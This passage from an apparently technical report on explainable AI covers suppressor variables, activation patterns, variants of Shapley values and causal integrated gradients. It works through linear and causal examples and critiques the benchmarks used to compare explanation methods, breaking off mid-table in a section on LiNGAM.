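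x1 = s + d

x2 = d

The best linear model has weights of 1 and −1, because x1 − x2 = s. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise from the signal. Someone who reads the weights as importance would conclude that both regions matter equally.

If the noise d rises by one unit, both readings rise by one unit and the prediction stays the same. The total effect of d is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and its correlation with the prediction is also zero. Removing x2 would still make the model much less accurate. If s and d have equal variance, x1 alone can explain only half of the variance of s, while the two readings together explain all of it.

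The total effect of x2 on the prediction depends on what x2 is. If x2 is the noise itself, setting it also changes x1, and the total effect is zero. If x2 is only a sensor's reading of the noise, somebody could tamper with that sensor without changing x1, and each unit added to x2 would lower the prediction by one. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between two examples in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. In one, x2 is a component of x1, and intervening on x2 leaves the output unchanged. In the other, the features only have correlated noise, and intervening on x2 through the noise could change the output, though not in a way that tracks the outcome.

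A least-squares model gives every input the same covariance with the prediction as with the outcome, so a suppressor that is uncorrelated with the outcome has a slope of zero. By the slope identity, its total effect and its back-door part must then add up to zero. If it has no open back-door path, its total effect is exactly zero, whatever its weight. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (XAI stands for explainable AI), consider exact cancellation between real variables irrelevant in practice, but with a suppressor, training the model produces the cancellation.

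#### How large a suppressor's weight can be

A formula in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* gives the standardised weight of either feature in a two-feature regression from three correlations. For the second feature it is

β2 = (r_Y2 − r_Y1·r_12) / (1 − r_12²)

where r_Y1 and r_Y2 are the features' correlations with the outcome, and r_12 is their correlation with each other. A suppressor has r_Y2 = 0, which leaves β2 = −r_12·β1. The weight is non-zero whenever the features are correlated and the first is related to the outcome. In Haufe's example with equal variances, β1 is 1.41 and β2 is −1.

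Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, warn that a suppressor's raw weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Standardising the weights prevents a pure suppressor from ranking first in a two-feature model, because the ratio of its weight to the informative feature's then equals, in size, the correlation between the features, r_12, which cannot exceed 1. In a larger model, a pure suppressor can still rank first. Suppose x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 + d and x3 = d, all the components are independent with equal variance, and the outcome is s1 + s2. The model needs weights of 1, 1 and −2, which become 1.41, 1.41 and −2 when standardised. The suppressor, x3, therefore has the largest weight but a total effect of zero.

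*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) uses geometry to explain why the weights alone don't show which inputs carry the signal. To cancel the noise, the weights must satisfy w·d = 0, where d now lists how strongly the noise enters each feature. The noise therefore largely determines the direction of the weights.

#### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe's 2014 remedy was to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features:

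a = Cov(X)·w

Each entry of a is the covariance between one feature and the prediction. In the two-sensor example, the entry for x1 is the variance of s and the entry for x2 is zero. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on brain recordings, applies this transformation to the weights of a classifier of magnetic signals measured around the head. The transformed weights placed the source of information at the back of the head after 100 milliseconds and nearer the temples after 300, as researchers expect for visual processing. The tutorial warns against trusting the patterns of a classifier that performs poorly.

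The remedy removes credit from suppressors, but it gives credit to by-products. Dividing a pattern entry by the feature's variance gives the slope, so patterns include the back-door part. In the three-feature system, the pattern entries are 0.98, 1.10 and 1.15, and the feature that the model ignores ranks first.

#### The benchmark

Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested how often explanation methods rate suppressors as important. They generated 8 × 8 pixel images in two classes. The signal that distinguished the classes appeared in the upper left and lower left, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper-right pixels were therefore suppressors, which a classifier could use to remove the distractor from the upper left. All pixels also had correlated noise. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each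 of five signal strengths. Accuracy ranged from chance, with no signal, to nearly perfect.

They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random signal pixel above a random pixel without signal, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Three methods stalled at about 0.6 even when the classifier was nearly perfect:

- LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single case;
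- permutation importance;
- empirical model reliance, a variant of permutation importance.

Patterns came close to 1, and so did FIRM, which is based on how the average prediction varies with a feature's observed value. Permutation importance gave much more credit to the distractor-only corner than to the signal-only corner. In a harder version, where the signal appeared only under the distractor, the methods gave suppressors even more credit.

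The scoring favoured methods based on covariance, because it counted a pixel as important exactly when the pixel was associated with the class. A method would have gained credit for highlighting signal pixels even if the classifier had ignored them. The benchmark could therefore detect errors that come from ranking suppressors by weight, but not errors that come from ranking by-products by correlation. Wilming and colleagues also say their numbers may not carry over to other data.

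Their theoretical paper derives the scores for a two-feature problem with correlated noise. Weights, permutation importance, partial dependence plots, LIME and the usual Shapley values give the suppressor credit, while the pattern, FIRM and a plot of the average prediction among cases that share a feature value give it none. These last three methods condition on a feature instead of setting it, so they would also give credit to yellow fingers.

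#### Suppressors in non-linear models

Gjølbye and colleagues extended the pattern method to non-linear models. In their small example, s1, s2 and d are independent and symmetric around zero, and the label is the sign of s1·s2. The features are

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d

The best classifier takes the sign of (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which equals s1·s2. This score has a slope of s2 in x1, s1 in x2 and s1 − s2 in x3, so nearly every individual explanation based on slopes gives x3 credit. But if d rises by one unit, x1 and x3 rise by one and x2 falls by one, so the score changes by s2 − s1 + (s1 − s2) = 0. The noise therefore has no total effect on the score in any case, although its direct effect differs from case to case.

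Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear approximation around one case, then regresses the features on the approximation's output, using training records near that case. In the small example, this gives x3 a score of almost zero. Gjølbye and colleagues report that the method consistently outperformed others on images designed to contain suppressors. PatternLocal needs representative training data and enough records near the case being explained.

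### Does a suppressor deserve any importance?

Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should give a feature importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome, which they call the statistical association property. They argue this mainly because readers assume that an important feature has such an association. In an example from Wilming, Budding and colleagues, a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between the sexes. A model that subtracts the sex-specific baseline diagnoses the disease better, even if the disease is equally common in men and women. A doctor who sees that sex is "important" may conclude that it affects the risk, or may distrust a good model because they know it doesn't.

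The opposing view is that the model uses the suppressor, so an explanation of the model should include it. Chen and colleagues' phrase "true to the model" describes this aim. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may need a list of the features a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones, but they object that such a list does not explain how or why the model uses each feature. In their view, a weight on sex in a hiring model could mean that the model exploits differences between men and women or that it removes them.

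Both sides describe real properties of the same model. In the marker example, sex has a direct effect on the prediction but no total effect, and it has no effect on the disease. A clerk who enters the wrong sex will cause a wrong diagnosis, which a hospital should know about. The zero score that Haufe and colleagues want would hide this risk, but the weight alone would mislead a doctor looking for causes of the disease. Reporting the direct and total effects together would show that the model subtracts a baseline.

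The association property is both too weak and too strong as a general requirement. Yellow fingers satisfy it because they are associated with lung disease, although the risk model ignores them. In Gjølbye and colleagues' example, x1 and x2 fail it because the label depends on how the signals combine, so each feature alone is as independent of the label as x3 is. A method with the property would have to give all three features zero importance, even though x1 and x2 carry the signal. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear problems may not have a clear division between related and unrelated features.

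### What a score of zero means

Raskutti and colleagues avoid choosing one correct definition of importance. They ask what has to be true for a feature to count as irrelevant, and distinguish five answers:

- *Marginal*: knowing the feature alone reveals nothing about the outcome.
- *Conditional*: the feature reveals nothing more once all the other features are known.
- *Risk-based*: the best model of a chosen type predicts equally well without the feature.
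- *Functional*: changing the feature in the model's input, with the others fixed, never changes the output.
- *Causal*: setting the feature does not change the distribution of the outcome.

In a linear model, a feature's weight is zero exactly when the feature is functionally irrelevant. Marginal irrelevance implies zero correlation with the outcome, but the reverse doesn't hold, because a feature can be related to the outcome along a symmetric curve. Raskutti and colleagues define causal irrelevance for the outcome. Applied to the prediction instead, their definition requires the feature's total effect on the prediction to be zero at every value of the feature.

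The definitions disagree about most of the features discussed so far. The table assumes an accurate model that leaves out redundant features:

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional | Functional | Causal, for the outcome | Causal, for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy by-product of an input | relevant | zero | zero | zero | zero |
| Cause that acts only through another input | relevant | zero | zero | relevant | relevant |
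| Glucose, a consequence of diabetes | relevant | relevant | relevant | zero | relevant |
| Noise d in the two-sensor example | zero | relevant | relevant | zero | zero |
| One of two fair bits in an exclusive-or | zero | relevant | relevant | zero | zero |

Raskutti and colleagues list features like the exclusive-or bits as causally relevant in their simulations. This conflicts with their own definition, which involves setting one feature at a time, because setting a single bit has no average effect. Setting both bits together would reveal their effect.

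Risk-based relevance usually matches conditional relevance, but it also depends on the type of model. Suppose the outcome is X² and the features are X and X². X² adds no information beyond X, but a linear model still needs it as an input because it cannot square X. X² is therefore relevant for linear models but not for models flexible enough to compute it from X.

Redundancy can make every feature in a group look irrelevant. If X1 and X2 are identical and the model averages them, each is conditionally irrelevant because the other contains the same information, but functionally relevant because changing it changes the output. In the simulations with nearly identical pairs, retraining the model without one feature at a time gave low scores to all of the paired features. Removing every feature with a low score would have deleted the entire signal.

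Raskutti and colleagues apply the same definitions to fairness, asking in which sense a protected attribute should be irrelevant to the prediction. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute, and counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute leave the prediction unchanged. A model that perfectly removes the sex-specific baseline from the blood marker passes both tests. It fails a functional test, because two patients with the same marker reading but different recorded sexes receive different scores. A model without sex as an input would pass the functional test but fail the other two, because the marker's baseline would carry the difference between the sexes into the prediction.

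## How is one prediction divided among features that act together?

The effects described so far each concern one feature. Someone explaining a single prediction often wants to divide it among the features so that the parts add up to the whole, but the sum of single-feature effects can be too small or too large.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the features' average effects add up to less than the change in the prediction. A model predicts the probability of a heart attack from body mass index and hours of sleep. On average, each extra unit of body mass index raises the prediction by 1 percentage point, and each lost hour of sleep raises it by 2. For someone with 5 more units and 2 fewer hours than a comparison person, these effects add up to 9 points. But the two features may reinforce each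 other, so the prediction could rise by 11, and the average effects don't determine how to divide the other 2 points. In the exclusive-or example, the output is 1/2 above its average when A = 1 and B = 0, but neither bit has an average effect, so the average effects don't determine how to divide any of the difference.

In the three-feature linear system, the features' total effects can add up to more than the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. When X1 = X2 = X3 = 1, the prediction is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.30, and the average prediction is 0. The total effects are 0.98, 0.80 and 0, which add up to 1.78. The excess of 0.48 is X1's effect through X2, which is counted in the total effects of both features.

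### Averaging over all orders

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953 for players who earn a reward together. Applied to a prediction, it works as follows:

1. Start with no features known. The best available figure is the average prediction.
2. Choose an order and reveal the feature values of the case one by one. After each, recompute the average prediction given the set S of features revealed so far. Call this average v(S).
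3. Credit each feature with the change in v at its turn. The last v is the actual prediction, so the credits add up to the prediction minus the average.
4. Do the same for every possible order, and average each feature's credits.

With A = 1 and B = 0, revealing either bit first leaves the average at 1/2, and revealing the other raises it to 1. Each bit gets 0 in one order and 1/2 in the other, so its Shapley value is 1/4.

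Many orders share the same set S before feature i, so the average can also run over sets. With n features in a set N,

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖i} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random order. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so programs usually sample the sets.

Shapley values are the only way to divide a prediction among features that has all four of these properties: the values add up to the total being divided, a feature that never changes v gets zero, two features that always change v equally get equal values, and the values for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's values. Shapley values are also in the units of the prediction, so the features' own units don't affect the ranking.

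### Filling in the absent features

The steps above leave open how to compute v(S). A program can't run with some of its inputs missing, so the analyst has to fill in the absent features many times and average the outputs. There are three common ways to choose the values:

- *Marginal* values come from randomly chosen records, whatever the known features are.
- *Conditional* values come from cases that match the known features.
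- *Causal* values come from an intervention that sets the known features in the causal graph and lets the others respond.

Chen and colleagues' interventional version, described earlier, is the marginal one, and their observational version is the conditional one.

Suppose only X3 = 1 is known in the three-feature system. The predictor ignores X3, so marginal filling-in leaves the average prediction at 0. Among cases with X3 = 1, however, X1 averages 0.86 and X2 averages 0.90, so the conditional average is 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 1.15. Setting X3 has no effect on X1 or X2, so the causal average is 0. If X1 and the noise terms have normal distributions, the averages for all the sets are:

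| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v | Causal v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| X2 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| X3 | 0 | 1.15 | 0 |
| X1, X2 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| X1, X3 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| X2, X3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| All | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

In the causal column, X1 adds 0.98 in the three orders where it comes before X2, because X2 then responds to it. In the other three, X2 already has its value, and X1 adds only 0.50. The average is 0.74. X2 adds 0.80 before X1 and 0.32 after it, which averages 0.56. Averaging the other columns over orders in the same way gives the first two rows below, and the last row uses only the order X1, X2, X3, in which every cause comes before its effects:

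| Version | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50 | **0.80** | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.40 | **0.48** | 0.42 |
| Causal | **0.74** | 0.56 | 0 |
| Causal, causes first | **0.98** | 0.32 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1.30, so an analyst can't use the total to choose between versions. The marginal values are the direct effects. The conditional values rank X3 above X1, although the predictor uses X1 and not X3. Only the causal versions rank X1 first.

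One case isn't enough to rank the features for the whole model. When X1 is at its average of 0, for example, its value is zero in both the marginal and the causal version. Analysts therefore often average the absolute values over many cases. In this system, X2 stays ahead in the marginal version after averaging (0.64 against 0.40 for X1), and X1 stays narrowly ahead in the causal version (0.59 against 0.55 for X2).

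### The case against conditioning

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the SHAP software in 2017, defined its values using conditional averages. These are hard to estimate, so the software approximated them by treating the features as independent, which gives marginal values. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal values are the correct ones and that the definition should not have used conditional averages. They wrote their paper partly to stop others from trying to improve the software with more accurate conditional averages. They say that an earlier framework, the quantitative input influence of Anupam Datta and colleagues (2016), already contained all their ideas, at least implicitly.

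The proof uses the two identical binary features from the start of the report, where the function returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. With conditioning, revealing either feature also reveals the other, so whichever comes first gets the whole 1/2, and each feature's Shapley value, averaged over both orders, is 1/4. With marginal filling-in, the first feature gets 1/2 and the second gets nothing. A feature can therefore have a non-zero conditional Shapley value even if the function ignores it.

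This is consistent with the property that a feature gets zero if it never changes v, because conditioning lets the second feature change v even though it can't change the function's output.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear functions of three and ten simulated features, some with a weight of zero. Using smartphone motion data, they then repeatedly drew four of 561 features at random and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. The marginal values were much closer to the right answer than the conditional values.

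However, the "right answer" in these experiments was the formula for a linear model's marginal Shapley value, so marginal estimates could differ from it only through sampling error. The experiments measured how far conditional values depart from direct effects, but they could not show that an explanation should report direct effects. That claim rests on the argument about what the program does with its inputs.

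The same paper answers an objection to both marginal and conditional values. Suppose a function adds two independent features. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and otherwise 1, while the second is 1 or 2 equally often. When both are 2, the first gets a value of 0.1 and the second 0.5, so a reader who expects equally weighted features to get equal credit will misread the result. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi regard the unequal values as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find them reasonable, because a feature value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output.

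### The case for root causes

In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues accept the objection to conditioning but reject the marginal alternative. Marginal values include only direct effects, so they leave out the indirect effects of features such as genetic markers, which may affect a prediction mainly through other features. For their causal values, Heskes and colleagues treat each input as the real property it describes, so an intervention on one input can change the others.

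They compare the versions on four causal structures that produce the same data. The model uses only X2, and X1 predicts X2. With an effect of 0.8 for X2 on the prediction, an average increase in X2 of 0.6 per unit of X1, and both features equal to 1, the prediction is 0.80. The table gives the part credited to X1, and X2 gets the rest:

| Relation between the features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Conditional, causes first | Causal, causes first |
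|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| X2 causes X1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden common cause | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The marginal and conditional columns never change, because neither method uses the graph. Only the two causal columns give X1 credit exactly when changing X1 would change X2. (The last row describes a feedback loop, which a causal graph without cycles can't represent, so Heskes and colleagues treat it separately.)

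Heskes and colleagues argue for causal values by appealing to how people explain things. Season affects temperature, and temperature affects how many bicycles people rent. A day at 13 degrees is warm for winter but cool for autumn, so people would naturally explain its rentals differently in each season. Heskes and colleagues trained a model on rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December 2012, both days at about 13 degrees. With marginal values, both predictions were attributed almost entirely to temperature. With causal values, they were attributed to both season and temperature, and the explanations for the two days differed.

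If a program responds to the temperature entry the same way on both days, an auditor should get the same explanation for both, so the example does not show that marginal values misdescribe the program. Heskes and colleagues prefer causal values because they seem closer to human judgement, but they say user studies are still needed to confirm this.

The program can compute the values without a full causal model if the user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. In the bicycle data, the trend over time came first, then season, then weather. For each group, the user also says whether its features correlate because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. The program fills in absent features one group at a time, given the earlier groups. It also takes account of the known features in the same group if the group's features affect one another, but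 not if they share a hidden cause, because then setting one would leave the others unchanged.

Marginal and conditional values are then two extreme cases. Putting all the features in one group gives marginal values if the features share a hidden common cause, and conditional values if they all affect one another. An analyst who treats either as a measure of total effects is therefore making an assumption about the causal graph, perhaps without noticing.

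### Adding causes first

Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed another way to use causal knowledge, the asymmetric Shapley value. It averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, and it fills in absent features by conditioning. In the three-feature system, this method gives the same result as causal filling-in with causes first, because no variables are hidden and the known features always come before the absent ones in the causal order. X1 gets its total effect of 0.98, and X2 gets 0.32, the effect of the part of X2 that X1 does not explain.

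The drawback is that the values depend on arrows even when those arrows have no strength. Heskes and colleagues show this with the exclusive-or of two independent bits. When the output is 1, each bit gets 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first bit to the second, the data and the predictor stay the same, but the first bit must now come first in the order, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1/2. Values averaged over all orders stay at 1/4 each. Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in neural networks they trained on simulated data.

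The jump requires an interaction. If the predictor adds the features' contributions and the features are independent, every order gives the same credits, so a zero-strength arrow doesn't change them. In the bicycle data, adding causes first gave season most of the credit. Heskes and colleagues think adding causes first may suit cases with a clear sequence in time, where people tend to blame the root cause. They consider the average over all orders safer when the graph may be wrong.

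### Credit and prediction of change

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, the 2020 paper that objected to predictions for unfamiliar inputs, argues that fixing the mathematical problems with Shapley values adds complexity, such as a need for causal reasoning. It also argues that the values still don't suit the purposes for which people want explanations.

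The examples above support part of this criticism. In the three-feature system, the causal value of X1 is 0.74, but no intervention on X1 from 0 to 1 changes the average prediction by that amount. The value is an average of two effects, 0.98 from changing the real X1 and 0.50 from changing only the input. In the exclusive-or, each bit gets 1/4, but flipping either one changes the output by 1. Someone who wants to know the effect of changing a feature should therefore calculate it directly. Shapley values instead divide credit among features, and several divisions can be defensible.

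### Breakfast and the suppressor

Causal Shapley values don't remove the credit for carbohydrates in the breakfast example either. For the patient who ate 110 grams of carbohydrates (the average is 60) and has a glucose reading of 129 (the average is 115), the linear predictor gives a score of 0.050. This is 0.101 below the average score of 0.151, calculated from the predictor's rounded constant and weights. Without rounding, the average score is 0.150.

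If carbohydrates come first, setting them to 110 also raises glucose, and the two changes in the score cancel, so carbohydrates get 0. Glucose then gets −0.101. If glucose comes first, it gets +0.235. Carbohydrates can then no longer change glucose, so they get their full direct effect, −0.336. Averaging the two orders gives carbohydrates −0.168 and glucose +0.067.

Martin and Haufe found the same pattern in a simulation with a non-linear model. A negative value would fit the direct effect of carbohydrates, but Heskes and colleagues say their values explain the total effect, which is zero for carbohydrates. Adding causes before their effects would give carbohydrates 0 and glucose the whole −0.101.

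Do-Shapley, a method by Yonghan Jung and colleagues (2022), replaces the prediction with the outcome, so that v(S) = E[Y | do(S)]. Neither feature causes diabetes, so both get zero. These values don't help a doctor who wants to know which measurement reveals the disease.

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley, for the doctor who wants to detect the disease. It observes the feature under study and sets the other known features, which form its context:

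φ_cc(X_j) = Σ_S γ(S) · ( E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)] )

The weights γ(S) are the usual Shapley weights. Observing the feature lets glucose count as evidence of diabetes. Setting the context prevents collider bias, because intervening on glucose cuts the arrows into it from carbohydrates and diabetes. Once glucose is set, carbohydrates provide no information about diabetes, and their value is zero.

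For the patient above, the glucose reading alone leaves the probability at 15%, because 129 is halfway between the averages for healthy patients (109) and patients with diabetes (149). With carbohydrates set to 110 grams, the same reading lowers the probability to almost zero, because breakfast explains it. Glucose therefore gets the average of 0 and −0.15, which is −0.075. The patient's probability is 0.15 below the average, so half of the difference goes to neither feature. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their values generally don't add up to the full difference. They gave up this property because they treat the feature under study differently from its context.

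In another simulated example, they predicted diabetes from body mass index, current blood glucose and average blood sugar. Conditional values made a high body mass index look protective, because both sugar measurements are colliders between it and the disease. With cc-Shapley, body mass index had the expected positive sign. They also sampled 3,000 linear systems with eight features and examined how a second feature affected the first feature's importance. When the second feature was mainly a collider, conditioning on it often changed the first feature's coefficient a lot, while setting it by intervention made almost no difference.

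Because cc-Shapley observes the feature under study instead of setting it, it can give credit to a by-product of the real cause. For example, if smoking were the only other feature, yellow fingers would be credited with half of their association with lung disease, because the association disappears when smoking is set but remains when smoking is left out of the context. The method also needs the structural equations or a way to estimate them, and it fits two models for each feature and context. With eight features, each feature has 128 contexts.

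### Giving credit to arrows

Sun and colleagues divide the prediction among the arrows of the causal graph instead of its features. Their method, DAG-SHAP (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph), uses edge interventions, each of which fixes the value that one variable passes to another along a single arrow and leaves the first variable's other arrows unchanged. The analyst can therefore change what X1 contributes to X2 without changing the value of X1 that the predictor receives.

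The method adds the arrows one at a time, in every order in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. It averages each arrow's effect on the prediction over these orders, then gives each feature the sum for its outgoing arrows. In the three-feature system, the arrow from X1 to the prediction gets 0.50 and the arrow from X1 to X2 gets 0.48, so X1 gets 0.98. X2 gets 0.32 and X3 gets 0. In any linear system, the result is the same as adding causes before their effects.

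The two methods differ when features interact. Sun and colleagues object that adding causes first never gives a cause credit for acting together with its effects. In the exclusive-or with a zero-strength arrow from the first bit to the second, the first bit gets no credit. Edge interventions let the first bit's arrow to the output come after the second bit's, and they give the first bit 1/6 and the second 1/3. This is closer to the equal split, but the zero-strength arrow still changes the result.

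In the paper's example, X1 is uniform between 0 and 1, X2 is X1 plus independent noise with the same distribution, and the output is the larger of the two. For X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, the paper reports 1.5 for X1 and 0.5 for X2, and argues that X1 deserves more because it affects X2. That calculation uses a baseline of 0, but elsewhere the paper defines the baseline as the average prediction, which is 1 here. With that baseline, edge interventions give each feature 0.5, while causal Shapley values give 0.25 to X1 and 0.75 to X2. The example still shows that edge interventions give the upstream feature more credit than causal Shapley values do, but not that X1 should get more credit than X2.

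The paper's experiments compare five methods by their average error against a benchmark. For a neural network trained on simulated data with four features, the errors were:

| Method | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 |
| Marginal | 19.80 |
| Conditional | 31.02 |
| Causal | 58.75 |
| Causes first | 78.92 |

DAG-SHAP also had the smallest error on census data about income and on data about young men's wages. But Sun and colleagues built the benchmark by splitting each cause into separate copies, one for each of its outgoing arrows, then adding causes first. A copy with one outgoing arrow is almost equivalent to the arrow. As in the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, the benchmark had the method's answer built in, so a small error mainly shows that the program calculates what its designers intended.

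### Following the causes along a path

Shapley methods become slow with thousands of features, such as measurements of gene activity. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, October 2026) adapts a faster method, integrated gradients, to causal graphs. The ordinary version moves the inputs in small steps along a straight line from a baseline to the case being explained. At each step, it multiplies each feature's movement by the model's slope for that feature. Adding these products over all steps gives the feature's credit, and the credits add up to the change in the prediction.

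The causal version also asks why each feature moved:

1. For each feature with causes in the graph, train a surrogate model that predicts it from those causes.
2. Move all the features from the baseline to the case in small steps, as before.
3. At each step, use the surrogate's slopes to separate the part of a feature's movement that comes from its causes. The remainder is the feature's own.
4. Multiply both parts by the predictor's slope for that feature. Credit the remainder to the feature and the other part to the causes.

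In symbols, if γ_i is the position of feature i on the path, α runs from 0 to 1 along it, and F is the predictor, the credit for feature i is

R_i = ∫ (∂F/∂γ_i)(∂γ_i/∂α) dα + Σ_j ∫ (∂F/∂γ_j)(∂γ_j/∂γ_i)(dγ_i/dα) dα

The first term is the direct part, and the sum runs over the features j that i directly affects. In the three-feature system with a baseline of 0, X2 moves by 1, of which 0.6 comes from X1. X1 therefore gets 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.98, and X2 gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

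This formula follows only one arrow between features. A longer version follows two, the most the software supports. So if the model uses only X4 in the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → X4, credit reaches back to X2 but not to X1, even if X1 determines the other three features.

Michiels and colleagues tested causal integrated gradients on simulated systems with 100 to 1,000 features. They trained a Lasso to predict an outcome, then calculated each feature's true effect as the difference between the predictions with the feature set to its value in the case and to its baseline. They held the other root features, which have no causes in the graph, at their values. They then compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by true effect. For root features, causal integrated gradients reached an almost perfect rank correlation, with causal Shapley values close behind. Conditional Shapley values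 and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. Causal integrated gradients took minutes, while causal Shapley values took hours.

Unlike the benchmark for edge interventions, this one used an effect that could be obtained by intervening. It still favoured the method, because both causal methods received the true equations linking the features, and a method that passes credit upstream should do best on root features. Further downstream, credit and effect can differ. In the three-feature system, X2 gets a credit of 0.32, although setting it changes the prediction by 0.80. Michiels and colleagues report that their method also ranked best when they included all the features.

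Causal integrated gradients was then applied to gene activity in single cells to look for transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on or off. In simulated cells with a known regulatory network, a neural network predicted how far each cell had developed. Causal integrated gradients ranked the transcription factors that drove development higher than the other methods, and it worked better when it followed two arrows in the regulatory network instead of one.

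The second data set came from real blood cells, some of which researchers had exposed to interferon-β, a protein involved in immune responses. A neural network used the activity of 6,941 genes to predict which cells had been exposed. No true causal graph was available, so Michiels and colleagues took one from a database of known interactions and used another method to infer which transcription factors had responded. At ranking these factors above other genes, their method scored two to three times as high as ordinary integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a fast Shapley approximation for neural networks. The other two methods were better at finding the genes whose activity differed most between exposed and unexposed cells.

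These results fit the method's purpose, but the supplied graph already identifies many of the regulators, and the method shifts credit towards them. Michiels and colleagues checked whether the graph alone could explain the results in the simulated data, and found that the credits also varied with each cell's transition, which a fixed graph could not produce.

They also tested the method with errors in the graph. Extra arrows barely affected the results, presumably because a surrogate can learn that a false cause has little effect. Removing or reversing arrows made the results worse. A hidden common cause is harder to handle because no surrogate can learn its influence. Whichever surrogate the analyst chooses, the method treats that influence as part of the feature's own movement and gives the feature too much or too little direct credit.

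## What happens to the ranking when the causal graph is unknown or wrong?

An analyst can measure direct effects on the prediction without a causal graph, using only the predictor. An experiment can also measure a total effect without one. For example, a clinic could randomly assign patients to a higher or lower dose of a medicine, wait for their blood pressure and heart rate to respond, and run the fixed predictor on the new measurements. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the total effect of the dose.

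Experiments that change a feature take time, and nobody can run one on a feature such as age. An analyst who has only recorded data needs a causal graph to estimate total effects, and with the wrong graph may rank the wrong feature first.

### One correlation, three rankings

Suppose X1 and X2 each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. The model is 0.5·X1 + 0.8·X2. The total effects depend on why the features are correlated:

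| Reason for the correlation | Total effect of X1 | Total effect of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | **0.98** | 0.80 |
| X2 causes X1 | 0.50 | **1.10** |
| A hidden common cause affects both | 0.50 | **0.80** |

If X1 causes X2, the effects are the same as in the three-feature system described earlier. If X2 causes X1, raising X2 by one unit raises X1 by 0.6, which adds 0.30 to the effect of X2. If a hidden common cause affects both, each feature's total effect equals its weight.

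If all the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed), the means, variances and correlation determine the features' joint distribution. These are the same in all three rows, so you can't tell from the data which row is correct, however many records you have. Someone who relies on the first row would raise X1 by 2 to increase the average prediction by 1.96, but if either of the other rows is correct, the average will increase by only 1.

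A third variable can sometimes show whether X1 causes X2 or X2 causes X1. Suppose the analyst also records the season, which affects X1 but has no direct effect on X2, and that there are no hidden common causes. If X1 causes X2, the season is correlated with X2, but not among cases with the same X1. If X2 causes X1, then X1 is a collider, so the season and X2 are uncorrelated overall but correlated among cases with the same X1.

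The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, infers a causal graph from independences in the data. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if the two variables are independent given some set of the others. It then finds colliders and works out which other directions follow. Some links usually remain without a direction. The algorithm assumes that there are no hidden common causes. It also assumes faithfulness, which rules out independences that arise because effects happen to cancel.

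### How LiNGAM finds directions

LiNGAM, the method that supplied the graph for the car data, can find directions that the PC algorithm leaves open. It uses the shape of the noise. Suppose X1 is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise N is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, and X2 = 0.6·X1 + N. Both features again have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. (LiNGAM assumes continuous noise, but two values keep the arithmetic short.)

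Regressing X2 on X1 leaves N as the residual, and N is 0.8 half of the time whatever X1 is. Regressing X1 on X2 leaves a different kind of residual:

| X1 | N | X2 | X1 − 0.6·X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1.12 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.12 |
| −1 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −0.16 |

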